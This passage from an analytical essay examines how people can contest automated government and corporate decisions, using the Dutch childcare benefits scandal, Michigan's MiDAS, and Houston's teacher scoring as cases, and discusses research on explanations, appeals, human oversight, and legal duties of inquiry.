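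A self-learning model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators to select suspicious applications for officials to check by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the Dutch data protection authority later found its use discriminatory. But the model did not select all the parents who suffered. From 2013 a special team pursued childcare agencies it suspected of fraud, and the tax office stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents before investigating them individually.

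Some parents got no warning and no reasons, according to NL Times (2020). Officials then took an "all or nothing" approach: one small error, such as an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, could cost a family its whole allowance for the year. If the tax office thought a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the full sum in 24 monthly instalments. It could seize the cars of parents who could not pay and force the sale of their homes. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that penalties raised one couple's debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and that their two daughters went into care.

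Parents could object, but the tax office was slow to handle objections, and the administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The inquiry also found that officials had given incomplete information to get particular legal or political outcomes. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority called the rulings against parents "of an unprecedented seriousness".

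Other people's cases also went uncorrected. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families whom the tax office had treated disproportionately harshly. The state secretary who took over that autumn saw this as an isolated case and did not begin to doubt that view until March 2019.

Better explanations would have helped some parents. Those who knew which document was missing could have sent it, and a truthful description of the model would have revealed that it used nationality. But a parent who understood which contribution she had failed to pay would still have had to repay the whole year's allowance, and for years the courts would have upheld the demand. The law had no hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet had rejected one in 2004, in effect because it wanted the benefits office to operate like a machine.

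A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the legislature had limited people's access to justice and that the patterns behind the scandal persisted. It recommended a nationwide network to help people with legal and social problems, higher fees for legal-aid lawyers and a right to personal contact with officials. These measures would make a model's results easier to dispute without making the model easier to understand.

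### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. A federal appeals court described the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), at a stage when the court had to assume the claimants' allegations were true. If a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for an answer. The questionnaire often went to an online account the claimant had stopped using when the benefits ended. If no answer came, the system found fraud, and the state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount.

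People had 30 days to appeal, but many first learned of the finding when the state took part of their wages or their tax refund. Without effective notice, they could not benefit from the rest of the procedure.

The state later reviewed its fraud findings. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by software alone, or about 34,000, were wrong. Of the 22,589 findings in which a person played some part, 44% were wrong.

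A specific explanation would have helped many of these people if it had reached them. For example, the claimants alleged that the system spread earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter, much as the Australian welfare system spread them across a year. Someone who had worked only in the first month could have immediately explained why that was wrong. But even a clear explanation would have been no more useful than the questionnaire if it was sent to an online account the person no longer used.

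Claimants sued in 2015, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek damages from the state for violations of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Michigan agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly with EVAAS, software from SAS that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results. The district used low scores as a reason to end contracts. Teachers knew their scores and could challenge a dismissal, but they could not check the calculation. Their expert testified that checking it would require SAS's equations, code and assumptions, which the company kept secret.

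The district's policy on corrections would also have prevented even a teacher with perfect evidence from getting a score corrected. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He did not think SAS, the company that produced the teachers' scores, had to reveal its secrets. But he wrote that if an agency bases employment decisions on secret algorithms and cannot provide minimum due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

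The teachers needed to recalculate their scores, so a fuller description of the method would have helped them little. Even recalculating the scores would have protected them only against mistakes in the calculation. The judge rejected their separate argument that the scores were so poor a measure that the district's use of them was irrational, because the constitutional test of rationality is very lenient.

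### How explanations affect people who lose

In all three cases, people wanted to object but the procedure failed them. An explanation can also affect whether people want to object.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. The results appear in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among those told how the AI worked and 4.33 among those told how it had reached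 its recommendation. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, both groups given an explanation still leaned towards appealing.

An earlier experiment varied explanations, human oversight and appeals together. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a story in which a bank's algorithm refuses a loan to someone called Kim. Some participants saw how much weight each piece of information had and what would have led to approval. Some read that a bank employee checked cases the algorithm was unsure about. Some read that Kim could appeal, either by sending more information or by asking a different person for a new decision.

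| What the story included | Fairness of the information | Fairness of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.22 | no clear effect |
| Appeal | not among the main tests | 0.14 |
| Human oversight | not among the main tests | no effect found |

The figures are partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after excluding variation explained by the other factors. By convention, 0.14 is a large effect. The data were about seven times as likely if human oversight had no effect on procedural fairness as if it had one.

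The explanation did not change how fair the appeal seemed. The appeal also did not persuade participants that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, and ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed negative. A right to appeal seemed much fairer to participants than none, but they still doubted that it would achieve much.

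A later study found more support for human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then asked 223 participants about a city that looks for illegal rentals. Participants thought a human working with AI was more able and more benevolent than a fully automated system. The two studies may disagree because the setting and the human's role differed. Both measured what people thought of a procedure without testing whether it corrected any errors.

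### Acceptance or pacification?

A fall in appeals could mean that people rightly accept correct decisions. It could also mean that explanations pacify people who ought to object. The total number of appeals cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly:

| | No explanation | Informative explanation | Pacifying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
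| Appeals against the 100 wrong refusals | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Appeals against the 900 correct refusals | 270 | 160 | 180 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 200 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a third, but the informative one increases the number of wrongly refused people who appeal, while the pacifying one reduces it.

Fewer appeals may be a good thing. People who understand why they were correctly refused can avoid the wasted time and false hope of an appeal, which leaves reviewers freer to deal with stronger cases. Reviewers' time matters because British tribunals that hear appeals against official decisions have record backlogs, as Guy and Tomlinson wrote in 2026 on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, also cites research linking people's acceptance of official decisions to whether they think the procedure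 was fair. A court that explains its decisions may deserve more trust.

However, the Dublin findings give some reason to suspect that explanations pacify people. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. A polite, fluent letter from an LLM could presumably make people feel respected even if its reasons were false. The participants had no way to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, and the imaginary ruling contained no error for them to find.

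An experiment could separate the two effects by planting errors in half the decisions and seeing who appeals. A bank could learn something similar by having staff review a random sample of refusals that nobody disputed. If many are wrong, the low number of appeals doesn't show that customers have good reason to be satisfied. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues for studying explanations in relation to people's right to contest decisions, and for explaining why an organisation developed and deployed the system as well as what the system decided.

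### Does a human reviewer help?

Laws and policies often rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. Sales suggests that an official may lawfully use one if she can show meaningful oversight rather than "a token gesture", has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. English courts have held that a minister who rubber-stamps another person's advice has not made the decision.

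Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and doubted that people could perform the required oversight. Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it makes a flawed system look safe and lets the agency blame a front-line employee when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works.

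People vary in how much they defer to machines. In the experiments described earlier, people judging hotel reviews mostly ignored a more accurate AI, while recruiters with a good tool seemed to stop making an effort. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused their risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could also compare the score with the records and the caller's account.

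An essay in the online magazine Psyche raises a different objection, that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to create more mistakes than it removes. This is plausible if the reviewer looks at every decision. With the evaluator that is right about 980 of 1,000 applications, a reviewer who checks them all and reverses 80% of the wrong decisions but also 10% of the correct ones would correct 16 errors and create 98.

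But suppose she reviews only the decisions that people appeal. If there are 50 appeals and 10 concern wrong decisions, she corrects 8 errors and creates 4. The same reviewer now does more good than harm because a much higher proportion of the decisions she sees are wrong. She may also judge these cases more accurately, since people who appeal can send evidence that the system never had. The poor record of routine oversight is therefore a weak argument against appeals.

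Michigan's figures also support human involvement, because the error rate was about half as high when a person took part. But the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and even with a person involved, the procedure wrongly found fraud 44% of the time, which is still terrible.

### How often appeals succeed

American health insurance provides some of the clearest figures on appeals, though they cover decisions by both people and software. KFF, a health policy organisation, reports that private Medicare insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

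That amounts to about 306,000 reversals, a strong practical argument for a right to appeal. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than four in five, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some refusals may have been reasonable until a doctor sent a missing document. But about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If only one in ten of those was wrong, nearly as many errors went uncorrected as were corrected on appeal.

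Help probably affects who appeals and who succeeds. It could matter even more if a deployer used an LLM to decide the appeals. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026) reports on a study by Suttle and Lillis, which found that the quality of the arguments could significantly influence how LLMs decide hard legal questions from real cases. Human judges also respond to good arguments, and should, but a skilled advocate could win a weak case while Ms Varga loses a strong one because she wrote her letter herself. She could ask an LLM to help her write it, but so could every other applicant, including those with no grounds for complaint.

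### The duty to find out

English law may already require officials to ask questions about the AI advice they receive. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Applied to a risk score, the argument runs as follows:

- An official who relies on a score is using it as information about the case.
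- How much the score is worth depends on the data behind it and on how often it is wrong.
- An official who has made no effort to learn either cannot know how far to rely on the score.
- She has therefore not taken reasonable steps to inform herself, and her decision may be unlawful even if the score happened to be right.

The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the duty to local councils, and warns that a council may be in difficulty if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of important inputs. Sales would have courts examine similar matters, though he does not rest his argument on *Tameside*. He would have them consider whether the inputs are relevant to the decision, how well the system performs in practice, how important the omitted factors are, and how uncertain the link is between the inputs and the prediction.

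The Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment in *Bridges*, about police use of facial recognition, partly supports the argument. The court held that the police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, and that the manufacturer's wish to keep its data secret did not excuse them. The ruling concerned a specific duty to consider equality, so it does not prove that the general duty of inquiry requires as much.

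The general duty is also fairly weak. Officials decide how much to investigate, and courts normally intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A department might satisfy the duty by testing a system properly once, without investigating every score. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the duty is more demanding for some decisions to detain migrants, so courts may expect more where someone's liberty is at stake.

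Proving a breach is difficult. Sales notes that judicial review, in which courts examine whether official decisions are lawful, usually relies on written evidence and does not routinely require the disclosure of documents. Claimants would have to collect technical details and brief experts within short time limits. It is also unsettled whether they must show that the whole system is flawed. If they win, the court usually sends the decision back to the official, who may reach the same result again. The duty would not help Ms Varga, because it binds public bodies and not private banks.

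A current British dispute shows where the argument could matter for LLMs. The Home Office has used two LLM-based tools in asylum cases, one to summarise interviews and one to search for information about other countries' conditions. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) says the safeguards against inaccurate information entering decisions are inadequate, and finds no adequate assessment of how far the tools discriminate. The opinion is not a ruling, and neither tool gives a verdict on an asylum claim. But an official who reads only a summary cannot notice what it leaves out. She could explain her decision sincerely and in detail without knowing that the applicant had mentioned a threat the summary omitted. A loan officer who relied on an LLM's summary of Ms Varga's file would have the same problem.

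### Complaining together

The teachers' union brought the Houston case, claimants in Michigan sued on behalf of everyone in their position, and drivers' complaints led to the Uber fine. Acting together spreads the cost of lawyers and experts, and can reveal patterns not visible in a single case.

Stewart gives the example of iTutorGroup, whose hiring software rejected older applicants. In 2023 the American employment regulator, the EEOC, obtained $365,000 from the company. The regulator could show that the software rejected older applicants because it examined results across many applicants. A single rejected applicant would have known only that she had not got the job, and a plausible explanation about her qualifications might have ended the matter.

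Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked. The organisation still has to find out that something is wrong, so it depends on people who share their letters and files.

A collective case is less suited to unusual errors. A settlement may pay everyone by the same formula, which can undercompensate someone who lost a home and overlook someone whose problem had a different cause. A settlement may also come too late to prevent the harm, as in Michigan, so people also need a quick individual appeal.

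An individual appeal can achieve some of what a collective appeal would if the reviewer has to look beyond that one case. When Ms Varga sends the lender's letter, the bank could search its records for other postponed payments entered as missed, correct them, and reassess every applicant affected, including those who never complained.
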